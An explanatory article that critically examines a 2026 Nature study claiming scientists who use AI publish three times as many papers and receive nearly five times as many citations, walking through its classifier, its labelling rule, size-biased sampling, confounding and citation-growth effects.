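# Do scientists who use AI have better careers because of it? The January 2026 Nature study

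## The study and how it decided who uses AI

Natural scientists have used artificial intelligence (AI) as a research tool since the 1980s, when the usual forms were expert systems and small neural networks. A recent example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Researchers in a field called the science of science can study whether such tools also help their users' careers. They rely on records of who published what, with whom, and who cited it. These records cover millions of people but seldom show why one scientist adopted a method and a colleague did not.

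On 14 January 2026, *Nature* published a very large comparison of scientists who use AI with those who don't. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues reported that natural scientists who engage in AI-augmented research publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who do not, receive 4.84 times as many citations, and become leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. They also found that AI papers covered 4.63% less topical ground than other papers, and that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less. AI may cause all, part or none of each career difference between the two groups, and the answer depends first on how the researchers assigned scientists to them.

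Three of the four authors, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The fourth, James Evans, is a sociologist at the University of Chicago. Evans declared a commercial affiliation with Google, which develops AI. According to the declaration, Google had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier preprint of the study.

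### The data

The papers come from OpenAlex, an open database that held 265.7 million research papers in March 2025. The study used English-language journal and conference papers from 1980 to 2025 that had complete titles and abstracts, in six disciplines: biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. That left 41,298,433 papers and 5,377,346 researchers. The study excluded computer science and mathematics because most work that develops AI methods appears there, and its focus was scientists who use methods developed elsewhere.

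OpenAlex can file one paper under several disciplines, so the six disciplinary counts add up to 59.2 million, well above the number of papers. Medicine accounts for 24.3 million, or 59% of the corpus, and biology for 18.4 million. An average over "natural scientists" therefore largely reflects people who publish medical and biological research.

OpenAlex also groups papers by author. Its algorithm compares names, institutions, co-authors and citations and gives each author an identifier. Any such method makes some errors at this scale, and when the algorithm merges two people with the same name, it records them as one scientist with the output of both.

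### How the classifier works

Hao and colleagues couldn't read all 41 million papers, so they trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes. It builds on BERT, a language model far smaller than those behind today's chatbots, which turns a passage into numbers that reflect how its words relate to one another. A final layer turns those numbers into a probability that the passage comes from an AI paper. The researchers used two such models, one for the title, up to 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), and one for the abstract, up to 256. They averaged the two outputs to get the probability for each paper. The classifier doesn't use the rest of the paper, including the methods section.

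A model like this needs examples with known answers. The researchers used the place of publication as a stand-in instead of labeling thousands of papers by hand. In the first stage, the positive examples were 26,165 papers that had appeared in eight AI journals and conferences, including *Nature Machine Intelligence* and the International Conference on Machine Learning, and that OpenAlex also files under one of the six disciplines. The negative examples were 291,035 papers chosen at random from the others in those disciplines. The researchers trained both models on 90% of the examples, repeating AI papers until the two classes balanced, and kept the versions that scored best on the remaining 10%.

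The second stage widened the list of venues. The study ran the first-stage model over all of OpenAlex and averaged its probabilities for each journal and conference. A venue now counted as an AI venue if it had more than 100 papers and an average above 80%, or if its name included "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence". The study retrained the models on the resulting 31,311 positive and 231,258 negative examples, then applied the best ones to the whole corpus and identified 310,957 AI-augmented papers, 0.75% of the total.

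The procedure avoids a hand-picked list of keywords, which helps because the vocabulary of AI changed several times over the period studied. But the models learned to detect papers that resemble those in AI venues. A paper that presents a new neural network for reading chest scans fits that description much better than a paper on cell division that used a neural network to count cells, and some papers of the second kind must have been among the negative examples. The positive examples also don't separate research that uses AI from research about AI. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) makes this distinction by using a language model to extract the methods reported in each abstract, then counting works with AI methods separately from works that only contain one of 60 AI-related terms.

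All 31,311 positive examples in the second stage of training come from AI venues but belong to the six natural sciences. If the classifier labels most of them as AI, as it was trained to do, they make up about a tenth of all AI-augmented papers. The study left out computer science as a discipline, but some of its AI-using natural scientists are presumably AI researchers who apply their methods to medicine or biology and follow the publishing habits of AI research.

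### How accurate the labels are

To test the classifier's labels, Hao and colleagues drew 1,320 papers, 220 from each discipline, and recruited 12 experts. Three experts independently judged whether each paper was an AI paper, without knowing the classifier's label, and the majority view became the reference answer. According to the study's supplement, all 12 experts have a background in electrical engineering or computer science, and only two also list a natural science.

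The authors report two scores. Fleiss' kappa measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the share of pairs of judgements that agree, and $\bar P_e$ is the share that would agree if the raters assigned the same mix of labels at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts' kappa was 0.964. If half the papers in the sample concern AI, that corresponds to agreement in about 98% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The experts clearly shared an idea of what an AI paper is, but they could still all misjudge the same paper, for instance one that used AI without mentioning it in the text.

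F1 compares the classifier with the experts. It combines precision, the share of papers labelled AI that really are AI papers, with recall, the share of real AI papers that receive the label. With $TP$ for correct AI labels, $FP$ for false ones and $FN$ for AI papers that the classifier missed,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

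The classifier scored 0.875 overall. It scored somewhat lower on papers from before 2015 (0.852) than on those from 2015 to 2022 (0.896) or from 2023 onward (0.892). It scored highest in medicine, which helps because most of the corpus is medical papers.

The sample of 1,320 papers behind this score had a far larger share of AI papers than the full set of 41 million. A purely random draw of that size would contain about ten. The study doesn't report how many the sample contained, but its scores for small groups of papers make it possible to estimate the share. One group of 18 recent chemistry papers has an F1 of exactly 0.900, which is only possible with nine correct AI labels and two errors. The same calculation works for nine of the twelve groups from 2023 onwards. AI papers make up at least 41% of each of these nine groups, and at least 58% of one. What this means for precision across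 all 41 million papers depends on how the sample came to include so many AI papers, which the study doesn't explain.

If the researchers drew half the sample from papers that the classifier had already labelled AI, precision in the sample would carry over to the corpus. Recall cannot exceed 1, so an F1 of 0.875 would mean that precision was at least about 78%, and that at most some 69,000 of the 310,957 labels were wrong. But recall in the corpus would be almost unknown. About 660 unlabelled papers would stand for 41 million, so each AI paper missed among them would represent some 62,000 in the corpus.

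If they instead enriched the sample another way, such as by searching for likely AI papers, precision depends on how often the classifier labels an ordinary paper as AI. A rate of 0.1% would produce about 41,000 false labels, or 13% of all AI labels. A rate of 0.4% would produce about 164,000, or more than half. A sample of 660 ordinary papers would contain roughly one mistake at the lower rate and three at the higher, which is too small a difference to tell the two rates apart.

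In an example from the supplement, the classifier wrongly labelled a 2006 geology paper as AI because it gave weight to the words "representing" and "deep", where "deep" described uncertainty. Hao and colleagues conclude from the high F1 that such cases are rare and hardly affect their results, but that doesn't follow from the F1 alone, because it was measured on a sample with such a high share of AI papers.

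The preprint gives another reason not to rely on F1 alone. In it, Hao and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.876, nearly the same as in the published version, and identified 1,068,694 AI papers, 1.57% of a corpus of 67.9 million. Between the two versions, the corpus shrank by 39% and the number of AI papers by 71%. The discarded papers may have included an unusually high share of AI papers. Still, two versions of the method with nearly the same F1 gave estimates of AI's prevalence in the same six disciplines that differ by a factor of two.

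### What counts as AI, and who counts as a user

The study divides its period into three eras: machine learning from 1980 to 2014, deep learning from 2015 to 2022, and generative AI from 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Only 4.8 million of the papers, about 12%, are from the generative AI era.

Most of the AI in the study is older than chatbots. Hao and colleagues counted the names of methods in the abstracts of the AI-augmented papers. The most common across all eras include support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two classes of data, and principal component analysis, which compresses many correlated measurements into a few. Convolutional neural networks, used mainly to analyze images, lead the list from 2016 onwards. Large language models first enter the top ten in 2023, in sixth place, and are third by 2025, behind convolutional networks and support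 vector machines. The typical AI user in these data is closer to a radiologist whose team trained a program to classify scans than to somebody using a chatbot.

Principal component analysis is another difficulty, because it is a standard statistical technique that many biologists use without thinking of it as AI. The classifier labelled only 0.75% of papers as using AI, so it almost certainly missed some that use the technique. Presumably it labels mostly those that also use the language of machine learning, which would mean the label depends on how scientists describe their work as well as on what they did.

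The study counts a scientist as an AI user, or adopter, if they have at least one AI-augmented paper, regardless of their position in the list of authors or how much of their work involves AI. A surgeon who contributed patient records to a single AI-augmented imaging study therefore counts as an adopter for an entire career. Scientists with many papers also have more chances to qualify than those with few, which matters a great deal for the first of the three figures. AI-augmented papers have between five and six authors on average, so one mislabeled paper can put a whole team in the wrong group.

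The classifier probably misses more AI papers than it wrongly flags. The authors acknowledge that their approach misses subtle and unmentioned uses of AI, and because the classifier reads only titles and abstracts, it cannot detect AI use that appears only in the body of a paper. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) tested a keyword search against a language model's full-text reading on research that relied on supercomputers. The keyword search missed 5,312 papers that the full-text reading identified as AI-related, more than twice the 2,254 it wrongly flagged. BERT handles varied wording better than a keyword list does, so these numbers do not transfer directly.

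Broader definitions give much larger totals. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts about 80,150 AI publications in the natural sciences in 2025 and puts AI at 5.8% to 8.8% of scientific output. That one-year total is a quarter of what the *Nature* study found over 45 years. Neither count is designed to include scientists who draft a manuscript with a language model but publish on something unrelated to AI. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an overview of AI in science, describes this use as growing, with rates that may approach 9% in mathematics.

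Some "non-AI" scientists therefore do use AI, and more of them in recent years than in earlier ones. If AI does help, counting them as non-users makes the measured gap too small. But the scientists the classifier identifies as users may differ from the rest in other ways. Some put AI in the title because the topic was attracting attention, and a paper on a fashionable topic may draw citations whatever its methods contributed.

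### Selection and confounding

Even with a perfect classifier, the main difficulty would remain. Scientists were not assigned to use AI or do without it, so those who took it up may already have differed from those who did not. A difference between groups that comes from who joins them, rather than from what joining does, is called selection. It often comes from a confounder, which is something that affects both whether a scientist uses AI and how their career goes.

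In a hypothetical group of 200 scientists, half work in well-funded laboratories and half in poorly funded ones. The well-funded laboratories can pay for computers and a data specialist, so most of their members use AI. They can also pay for technicians and equipment, so their members publish more. AI has no effect on output in this example, so users and non-users within each kind of laboratory publish the same number of papers.

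| Laboratory | AI users | Non-users | Papers per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well funded | 80 | 20 | 6 |
| Poorly funded | 10 | 90 | 2 |

The 90 users publish 5.6 papers a year on average, and the 110 non-users publish 2.7. AI users appear twice as productive, although AI did nothing, because funding is a confounder. Comparing users with non-users within each row of the table would remove the false effect, since both groups publish six papers a year in one row and two in the other. That requires a record of each laboratory's funding, and of every other confounder that matters: field, supervisor, ambition and access to data. A publication database holds only some of these.

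Data on millions of scientists help distinguish a real gap from chance, but they don't show what causes the gap. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two groups did not really differ and only chance were at work. Hao and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the gaps in papers and citations in every discipline, so chance is not a serious explanation for either. But the imaginary scientists differ for a reason other than chance. If there were 200,000 of them in the same proportions, users would still publish twice as much. The margin of error around that ratio would be about thirty times narrower and the p-value would be practically zero, but the gap would still reflect the same mixture of causes. Hao and colleagues concede that they cannot fully establish a causal link.

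The researchers repeated the analysis on the 23.6 million papers that also appear in Web of Science, a more selective database, and found consistent results. This is good evidence that the gaps do not come from OpenAlex's particular coverage. It still cannot rule out funding as an explanation, because well-funded laboratories publish in the journals that both databases index.

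## Three times as many papers

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who adopt AI "annually publish 3.02 times more papers" than those who don't. Adopters publish more in all six disciplines, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

In the study, "3.02 times more" papers means 3.02 times as many, so for every paper that the average non-adopter publishes in a year, the average adopter publishes about three. Read strictly, the phrase would mean 4.02 times as many, since the extra papers would come on top of the original ones. But the University of Chicago, where Evans works, announced the result as "3.02 times as many papers", and Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) also gives it as three times as many.

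### What goes into the average

The article doesn't explain how the researchers calculated annual output from publication records, which can be done in several ways. A scientist who published ten papers in five separate years of a twenty-year career averages half a paper a year over the whole career, but two a year if only the years with a publication count. The second method therefore makes occasional authors look more productive. Non-adopters probably include a higher share of occasional authors, so the choice of method could change the ratio considerably.

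It is also unclear whether the count includes papers from before a scientist's first AI paper. For the analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues sorted people by whether they had ever published an AI-augmented paper. If they did the same here, a chemist with 60 ordinary papers from 1995 to 2019 and one AI paper in 2020 would count as an adopter with 61 papers, although AI cannot have caused the first 60. If they instead started counting at the first AI paper, the count would cover mostly later career years, when many scientists run a group and are named as authors on its papers, so a fair comparison would need non-adopters at the same career stage. The methods section doesn't settle either point, but the code Hao and colleagues released on GitHub should.

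There is also a question about who is in the comparison. The study's supplement, included in a revised version of the preprint, *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), describes the main analysis of output and citations as covering 2.3 million scientists with complete career records, but the chart of annual output gives the number of scientists as 5,377,346.

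Even the larger number probably leaves out many authors. Non-AI papers have 6.9 authors on average and AI papers 5.6, so the 33.5 million papers in the analysis of team size list roughly 230 million names, counting repeats. Divided among 5.4 million people, that is more than 40 papers each, far more than most scientific authors ever publish. The researchers presumably applied some filter that the article doesn't describe. Such details can matter a lot. The first preprint, with a larger corpus and more than three times as many AI papers, put the gap in output at only 67.37%, or 1.67 times as many papers.

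### How the label favors prolific scientists

A scientist needs only one AI-augmented paper to count as an adopter, so scientists who publish more have more chances to qualify. This alone can produce a large gap in output between adopters and other scientists, even if AI has no effect on how much they publish.

Suppose that each paper has the same small probability $p$ of getting the AI label, whoever wrote it. A scientist with $n$ papers stays a non-adopter only if all $n$ go unlabelled, which has probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability of being an adopter is therefore

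$$P(\text{adopter} \mid n) = 1-(1-p)^n \approx pn,$$

where the approximation holds as long as $pn$ is small. A scientist with twice as many papers is about twice as likely to count as an adopter. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling. It also explains why students report larger classes than a school's own average: a class of 40 contains 40 students who can report it, and a class of 10 contains only 10.

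To get the average number of papers among adopters, weight each scientist by the chance of being one:

$$\frac{E[n \cdot pn]}{E[pn]} = \frac{E[n^2]}{E[n]} = \mu\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\right)$$

$E$ is the average over all scientists, $\mu$ is the mean number of papers and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much scientists differ in the number of papers they write. The labelling probability $p$ cancels out. When adopters are rare, everyone else averages close to $\mu$, so the ratio between the two groups is about $1+\sigma^2/\mu^2$. If all scientists published the same number of papers, the ratio would be 1. It reaches 3 when the standard deviation is about 1.4 times the mean, which is quite possible in science, where many people write a handful of papers and a few write hundreds.

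A small example shows the size of the effect. Imagine 100 scientists with careers of the same length. Ninety have written 5 papers each and ten have written 50 each. Each paper has a 1% chance of an AI label, close to the 0.75% in the real data, and AI has no effect on anybody's output.

| Papers each | Scientists | Chance of being an adopter | Expected adopters | Expected non-adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
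| 5 | 90 | 4.9% | 4.41 | 85.59 |
| 50 | 10 | 39.5% | 3.95 | 6.05 |

The prolific ten are a tenth of the scientists but nearly half of the adopters. Adopters average about 26 papers and non-adopters about 8, a ratio of 3.3. (The approximate formula gives the adopters 29 papers, a little too high, because 50 papers at 1% is no longer a small $pn$.)

In this example, more than half of the adopters and most of the non-adopters have only 5 papers, so the median is the same in both groups. The whole gap between the means comes from the few prolific scientists. The supplement compares adopters' and non-adopters' citations at several points of the distribution as well as on average, but it compares their output only on average, the measure most affected by a few prolific scientists.

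The example illustrates the bias but doesn't estimate its size. Other numbers could easily give a ratio of 2 or 5, and three features of the real data could make the bias smaller or larger.

The study compares papers per year, not career totals. This removes the part of the bias that comes from some people having published for longer, but not the rest. If a scientist publishes $r$ papers a year for $T$ years, the chance of being an adopter is about $prT$. If pace and career length are unrelated, adopters then average $E[r^2]/E[r]$ papers a year, which is the earlier formula with rates in place of totals. In practice, scientists with longer careers also seem to publish faster, which makes the bias somewhat larger. According to the supplement, researchers with at least ten consecutive years of publications are more productive than those with at least five.

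Timing could also explain part of the difference. AI papers were very rare in the 1980s, and their share of all papers has since grown about elevenfold in geology and more than fiftyfold in biology, so adopters are mostly recent scientists. Teams also grew over the same period, and larger teams raise everyone's paper count without any extra work. If two groups of three each write one paper a year and then start putting all six names on both, every member goes from one paper a year to two. In a comparison that pools all the years since 1980, some of this change would look like an effect of AI.

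Clustering has the opposite effect. The example spreads AI papers evenly over all scientists, but some scientists specialize in AI methods and write many such papers, while others write none. Suppose that only one scientist in ten, in both the prolific and the ordinary group, ever uses AI, and that each of their papers has a 10% chance of being labeled as AI. AI papers still make up 1% of the total, but the ratio falls from 3.3 to 1.6. If the specialists wrote only AI papers, the ratio would fall to 1.

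The real data must lie somewhere in between. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers are more common in topics whose abstracts often mention data, and the correlation rose from 0.24 in the machine learning era to 0.43 in the most recent era. This is evidence that AI papers cluster by topic, but it also makes topic a possible confounder, because researchers in a field with plenty of ready-made data may publish faster whether or not they use AI. The classifier's mistakes, however, probably affect specialists and everyone else alike. To the extent that they do, false labels have the same effect as in the first example.

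OpenAlex's errors in telling authors apart add to the bias, because two people merged into one have two people's chances of an AI paper.

The researchers could remove most of this effect by picking one paper at random from each scientist's record and classifying the scientist by that paper alone. Everyone would then have one chance to count as an adopter, however much they had published. In the example above, the ratio would drop from 3.3 to 1. With more than five million scientists, the test would still leave tens of thousands of adopters. Differences in funding, field and ambition would remain, but a ratio near 3 would show that the labelling rule wasn't responsible. Hao and colleagues don't report such a test.

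The gap's consistency across disciplines doesn't help show whether AI caused it. If AI did, the gap might well appear in biology, physics and geology alike. But the labelling rule would also produce a gap in all six disciplines, because each has a prolific minority.

### Scientists who publish every year

To check whether the gap depends on people who publish only briefly, Hao and colleagues repeated the comparison among researchers with unbroken publication records of at least five years, and again with at least ten.

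| Group | Researchers | Papers per year, adopters to non-adopters | Citations per year, adopters to non-adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the main comparison | 5,377,346 | 3.02 | 4.84 |
| Five or more consecutive years | 1,495,265 | 2.40 | 3.88 |
| Ten or more consecutive years | 525,716 | 2.41 | 4.31 |

Adopters' lead in output shrinks from 202% to about 140%, which suggests that short or interrupted careers account for some of the original gap. Most of the gap remains, and the authors take this to confirm that adopting AI helps careers.

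However, the check restricts how continuously people publish, not how much. A scientist who publishes one paper a year for ten years passes it and has 10 chances to be counted as an adopter. The head of a large laboratory who publishes twenty a year also passes and has 200 chances. If 90 scientists publish one paper a year for ten years, 10 scientists publish ten a year, and each paper again has a 1% chance of being labeled as using AI, then all 100 scientists pass the stricter version of the check. Even if AI has no effect, adopters would still publish 3.5 times as many papers on average as the rest. A result of 2.4 is therefore about as compatible with size bias as the original 3.02.

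It is also unclear whom the check includes. The supplement gives the two groups as 52.30% and 18.39% of all researchers in the dataset, but they are only 28% and 10% of the 5.4 million in the main comparison. The percentages exactly fit a different total in the supplement, the 2,858,901 scientists who have complete career records when two years without a paper count as leaving science. That set leaves out everyone who is still publishing. If the researchers drew the continuous publishers from it, we can learn little from the check about scientists active today, who are the most likely to use AI.

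A better control for size bias is to compare people who published at the same rate before any of them adopted AI. The authors made a similar comparison and found that adopters were ahead by 9.61% in the tenth year of their careers.

### How AI could raise output

None of this means that AI has no effect on output. Hao and colleagues think the advantages probably come from better modelling and prediction of data in each field. In an interview with Brown (2026), in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, Evans described AI as good at pulling "needles from haystacks", that is, at finding faint patterns in large datasets. (Brown's article calls the non-adopters "comparable peers", but the threefold gap comes from a comparison that didn't make them comparable.)

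Any such explanation has to account for adopters' papers without AI as well. If AI-augmented papers alone made up the difference, they would have to be two-thirds of everything adopters publish. A scientist needs only one such paper to count as an adopter, and these papers are only 0.75% of the corpus, so their share of adopters' output is almost certainly much lower. Most of the extra papers must therefore be ones in which the classifier found no AI. AI could still have helped with those, perhaps by freeing time or by doing work that the abstract doesn't mention, but its effect would have to extend well beyond the papers used to identify adopters.

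Faster analysis is the most obvious way to free time. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they spent most of that time on more research. The scientists estimated the savings themselves, and most of the research team works for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI. Even if their estimate is accurate, the savings are small compared with a threefold gap in papers. Someone who now finishes 50 hours of work in 43 could do about 16% more in the same week.

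Much of that saving also comes from chatbots, which the *Nature* study mostly doesn't capture. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Scientists counted as non-adopters in the *Nature* study can also draft papers with chatbots, and any benefit raises the comparison group's output.

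AI can also automate measurement. A program that counts cells or outlines tumors in scans replaces hours of manual work per image, so a team can study thousands of images instead of dozens. According to Codreanu and colleagues, specialized models mainly supply predictions, generated data and classifications. *AI in Science*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, describes AI as a better way to search large numbers of combinations, with returns that differ between data-rich fields such as biology and fields such as physics.

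AlphaFold is a useful case because it arrived at a known date and predicts protein structures, which laboratories otherwise measure slowly. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. But laboratories determined structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before. Because the increase is relative, some of it may be research that moved away from proteins with known structures, which would not raise the total.

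Laboratory work limits the gains elsewhere too. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is helping researchers less in the lab, and the scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. When a paper needs six months of experiments, faster analysis at the end saves only a small part of the total time.

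Collaboration is more likely to have a large effect on publication counts. A scientist who can train an image classifier is useful to many groups that have images and nobody to analyze them, and each project can add a paper for a few weeks of work. The smaller teams on AI papers are partly consistent with this explanation. If 5.6 people can do what used to take 6.9, the same workforce can staff about 24% more papers. But AI papers may have fewer authors because many reuse existing data and need no one to run experiments or recruit patients. Extra papers from collaboration would help the career of the scientist who has the skill, but they would overstate the gain to science, because each paper counts in full for every co-author.

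AI may also change how long scientists spend on each paper. The biologist Carl Bergstrom and colleagues modelled this with optimal foraging theory, which biologists use to predict when an animal will leave one food source for the next. The Chinese news article *Scientists Using Large Language Models Will "Do More, but Worse"* (Li, 2026) reports that the model divides a project into discovery, required work such as figures and a first draft, and optional work such as follow-up experiments. It assumes that language models are cheap and accurate, and that they speed up every stage. Because the next project takes less time to start and write up, scientists do best to skip more of the optional work and move on. The model predicts that each scientist will write more papers, with no improvement in quality.

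## Nearly five times as many citations

The largest of the study's career figures concerns citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones. According to Hao and colleagues, adopters receive 4.84 times as many citations a year as non-adopters. (The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* has 4.85 instead, a trivial difference.)

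### More papers or more citations per paper

Scientists with more papers collect more citations, even if each paper attracts no more attention than anyone else's. Adopters publish 3.02 times as many papers, so dividing one ratio by the other gives a rough idea of how much better each paper does:

$$\frac{4.84}{3.02} \approx 1.60$$

Adopters publish about three times as many papers, so they would receive about three times as many citations even if their papers were cited at the same rate as everyone else's. Their papers are also cited 1.6 times as often, which brings the gap to nearly five times. Most of the citation gap therefore comes from the output gap and has the same problems, including a labelling rule that is more likely to count prolific scientists as adopters. In the imaginary group, 90 scientists have 5 papers each and ten have 50 each. If those ten also received twice as many citations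 per paper, adopters would receive 4.4 times as many citations as non-adopters, even though AI helped no one.

The figure of 1.6 is only approximate. Dividing two group averages gives the citation rate of all the group's papers pooled together, so prolific scientists count for more. Career length may also matter. The article doesn't explain how it calculates a scientist's annual citations, but if it counts the citations all their papers receive in a year, scientists with longer careers have an advantage. Suppose two chemists each publish two papers a year, and every paper receives one citation a year. The one who started five years ago has 10 papers and receives 10 citations a year, while the one who started twenty years ago has 40 papers and receives 40 citations a year, four times as many.

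Still, the factor of 1.6 doesn't seem to come mainly from non-adopters who published only briefly. The same division gives 1.6 among scientists with at least five consecutive years of publications and 1.8 among those with at least ten.

### Citations to AI papers

Hao and colleagues also compared papers directly. They counted the citations that 27,405,011 papers with complete reference records received in each year after publication. On average, AI papers received 98.70% more citations a year than other papers, or almost twice as many.

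This factor of two is higher than the 1.6 for adopters' papers, mainly because adopters' totals include all their papers that don't use AI. The comparison between papers also leaves out about a third of the corpus and counts each paper once, while the comparison between scientists can count a paper with six authors six times.

In fact, 1.6 is surprisingly high. Let $s$ be the share of adopters' papers that use AI, and let $x$ be the citation rate of their other papers relative to those of non-adopters. If AI papers receive 1.99 times the ordinary rate, then

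$$1.99\,s + x\,(1-s) = 1.60$$

If adopters' papers without AI received no more citations than non-adopters' papers, $x$ would be 1 and AI papers would have to make up 61% of adopters' output. The real share is almost certainly much lower. If it is a quarter, $x$ is 1.47, and if it is a tenth, $x$ is 1.56. So adopters' papers without AI probably receive around 50% more citations than non-adopters' papers. AI may have contributed to that indirectly, for instance by making its users better known, but a simpler explanation is that adopters tend to be people whose work attracts more citations anyway, because of their ability, laboratory, field or career stage.

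### A few papers get most of the extra citations

The twofold average is also a poor guide to the typical AI paper. At the 99th percentile, which only one paper in a hundred exceeds, AI papers receive 152.39% more citations a year than non-AI papers. At the 95th percentile the lead is only 48.27%. The proportion of papers with fewer than three citations a year is just 2.49% lower for AI papers. Since the average lead is about twice the lead at the 95th percentile, most of it probably comes from the top few percent of papers.

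The study's measure of inequality points the same way. The Gini coefficient compares the typical difference between two papers with the average number of citations:

$$G = \frac{E\,|x-y|}{2\mu}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the citation counts of two papers picked at random, and $\mu$ is the mean count. The coefficient is 0 if all papers receive the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper receives all of them. It is 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for the rest. The top 22.20% of AI papers receive 80% of all citations to AI papers.

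A log-normal distribution is a common model for quantities, such as income, where a few values are very large. If citations followed this distribution, these two coefficients would imply that the median AI paper receives 26% of the AI average and the median non-AI paper 36% of the non-AI average. The median AI paper would then have about 45% more citations than the median non-AI paper, less than half of the average lead. Real citations don't follow this distribution exactly, and the small lead at the 95th percentile suggests that the typical lead is smaller still.

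### Reviews, passing mentions and journals

Review articles, which summarize earlier research, often attract many citations. If AI papers included more of them, this could inflate the gap. Hao and colleagues removed reviews, editorials and similar pieces, which made up 9.26% of the papers, and AI papers still had more citations.

They also checked whether later authors built on AI papers or only mentioned them in passing. They separated "core" citations from superficial ones with a method that three of them had published with two colleagues in 2024. AI papers received 98.70% more core citations, exactly the same figure as for all citations. Both figures can be right only if core citations make up the same share of all citations for AI and non-AI papers, so one of them may be a copying error.

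The study also compared the share of AI papers across journal quartiles from Journal Citation Reports, a commercial database that ranks the journals in each subject by how many citations their papers receive. The share is 18.60% higher in top-quartile journals than in journals overall, and 1.59% higher in the second quartile. This suggests that editors and reviewers also value AI papers, or at least expect readers to cite them. But journal placement can explain little of the citation gap. If half of all papers were in top-quartile journals and received three times as many citations there as elsewhere, being 18.60% more likely to appear in those journals would raise AI papers' average citations by only about 9%.

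### Growing topics and the nanotechnology comparison

Citations also depend on how many people write papers that could cite a given one. Suppose that the number of papers on a topic grows by a fraction $g$ each year, that each paper makes $R$ references to earlier papers on the topic, and that a share $w(a)$ of those references go to papers that are $a$ years old. In its $a$-th year, the average paper then receives

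$$c(a) = R\,w(a)\,(1+g)^a$$

citations, because $(1+g)^a$ times as many papers now appear each year as when it came out. On a topic that grows by 5% a year, this factor is 1.28 after five years. On one that grows by 20%, it is 2.49. Papers on the second topic therefore receive 1.95 times as many citations, although they are no better and their readers have the same habits. That is nearly the whole gap between AI and non-AI papers.

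The real effect is probably smaller. In biology, AI's share of papers has grown by about 9% a year since 1980, which would give a factor of about 1.55 after five years. Even that assumes that the citations to AI papers come from other AI papers. Hao and colleagues found that more of them come from non-AI papers, which outnumber AI papers by more than 130 to 1. Growth could still explain a good part of the gap, especially if the wider topics in which scientists use AI, such as medical imaging, are also growing quickly.

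To test whether other new technologies show the same pattern, the researchers looked at nanotechnology papers, which they identified by the word "nano" in the title. These papers also had an advantage, but it eventually disappeared, while AI papers stayed ahead even decades after publication. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI has a more lasting influence.

But topic growth would produce the same difference. Nanotechnology took off in the 1990s, so the boom may have ended while people were still citing its early papers. AI's growth was still accelerating in 2025, so the number of potential readers for a neural network paper from 1995 is still growing rapidly. A fairer test would compare AI papers with non-AI papers on topics growing equally fast.

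### What the comparison controls for

The citation comparison accounts for some differences between papers. It compares papers of the same age, so older ones don't benefit from having had more time to collect citations. AI papers also get more citations when reviews are excluded, and in each of the study's three eras.

Comparing papers within the same era only partly controls for publication date. The machine learning era includes papers from both 1985 and 2012, and because science has grown, a 2012 paper had more potential citers in its first five years. AI papers cluster toward the end of that era, so they tend to have this advantage. The generative AI era is more informative because it covers only about two years, and AI papers still receive more citations there.

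Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation. AI is more common in data-rich topics, which may attract more citations for other reasons. Hao and colleagues divided the corpus into 1,883 topics and checked whether AI was more common where non-AI papers already received many citations. The correlations with citations and funding priority were both below 0.1 in every era. This is fairly good evidence that scientists don't simply use AI on the most cited topics. However, a topic can include both booming and stagnant lines of research. The researchers repeated their analysis of topical breadth within groups of similar topics, but they don't report doing the same for citations.

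The comparison of papers also doesn't adjust for the laboratory, the authors' earlier records, the number of authors or the journal. When the researchers matched scientists on their early citations, adopters were only 24.45% ahead in the tenth year of their careers.

Other studies control for more of these differences. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analyzed 1.1 million papers from 2004 to 2024, adjusting for field, year, and the number of references, authors, institutions and countries. Ten years after publication, AI papers were 9.6 percentage points more likely to be among the most cited 10% of papers in their field and year. Given the overall rate in their sample, that corresponds to about 32% of AI papers and 23% of others. The advantage is still substantial, but the study uses only seven broad fields, so an AI paper on brain scans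 and a survey of hospital nurses could both count as medicine.

The evidence is mixed on whether the citation advantage comes from stronger laboratories, which can more easily afford AI and whose papers attract attention anyway. Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, studied papers outside computer science that cite AI research. Institutions with intermediate AI capability had larger proportional gains than the leading ones, which doesn't fit the idea that the advantage only reflects elite institutions. But senior scientists gained more than junior ones from citing any AI research at all, which could be an effect of reputation.

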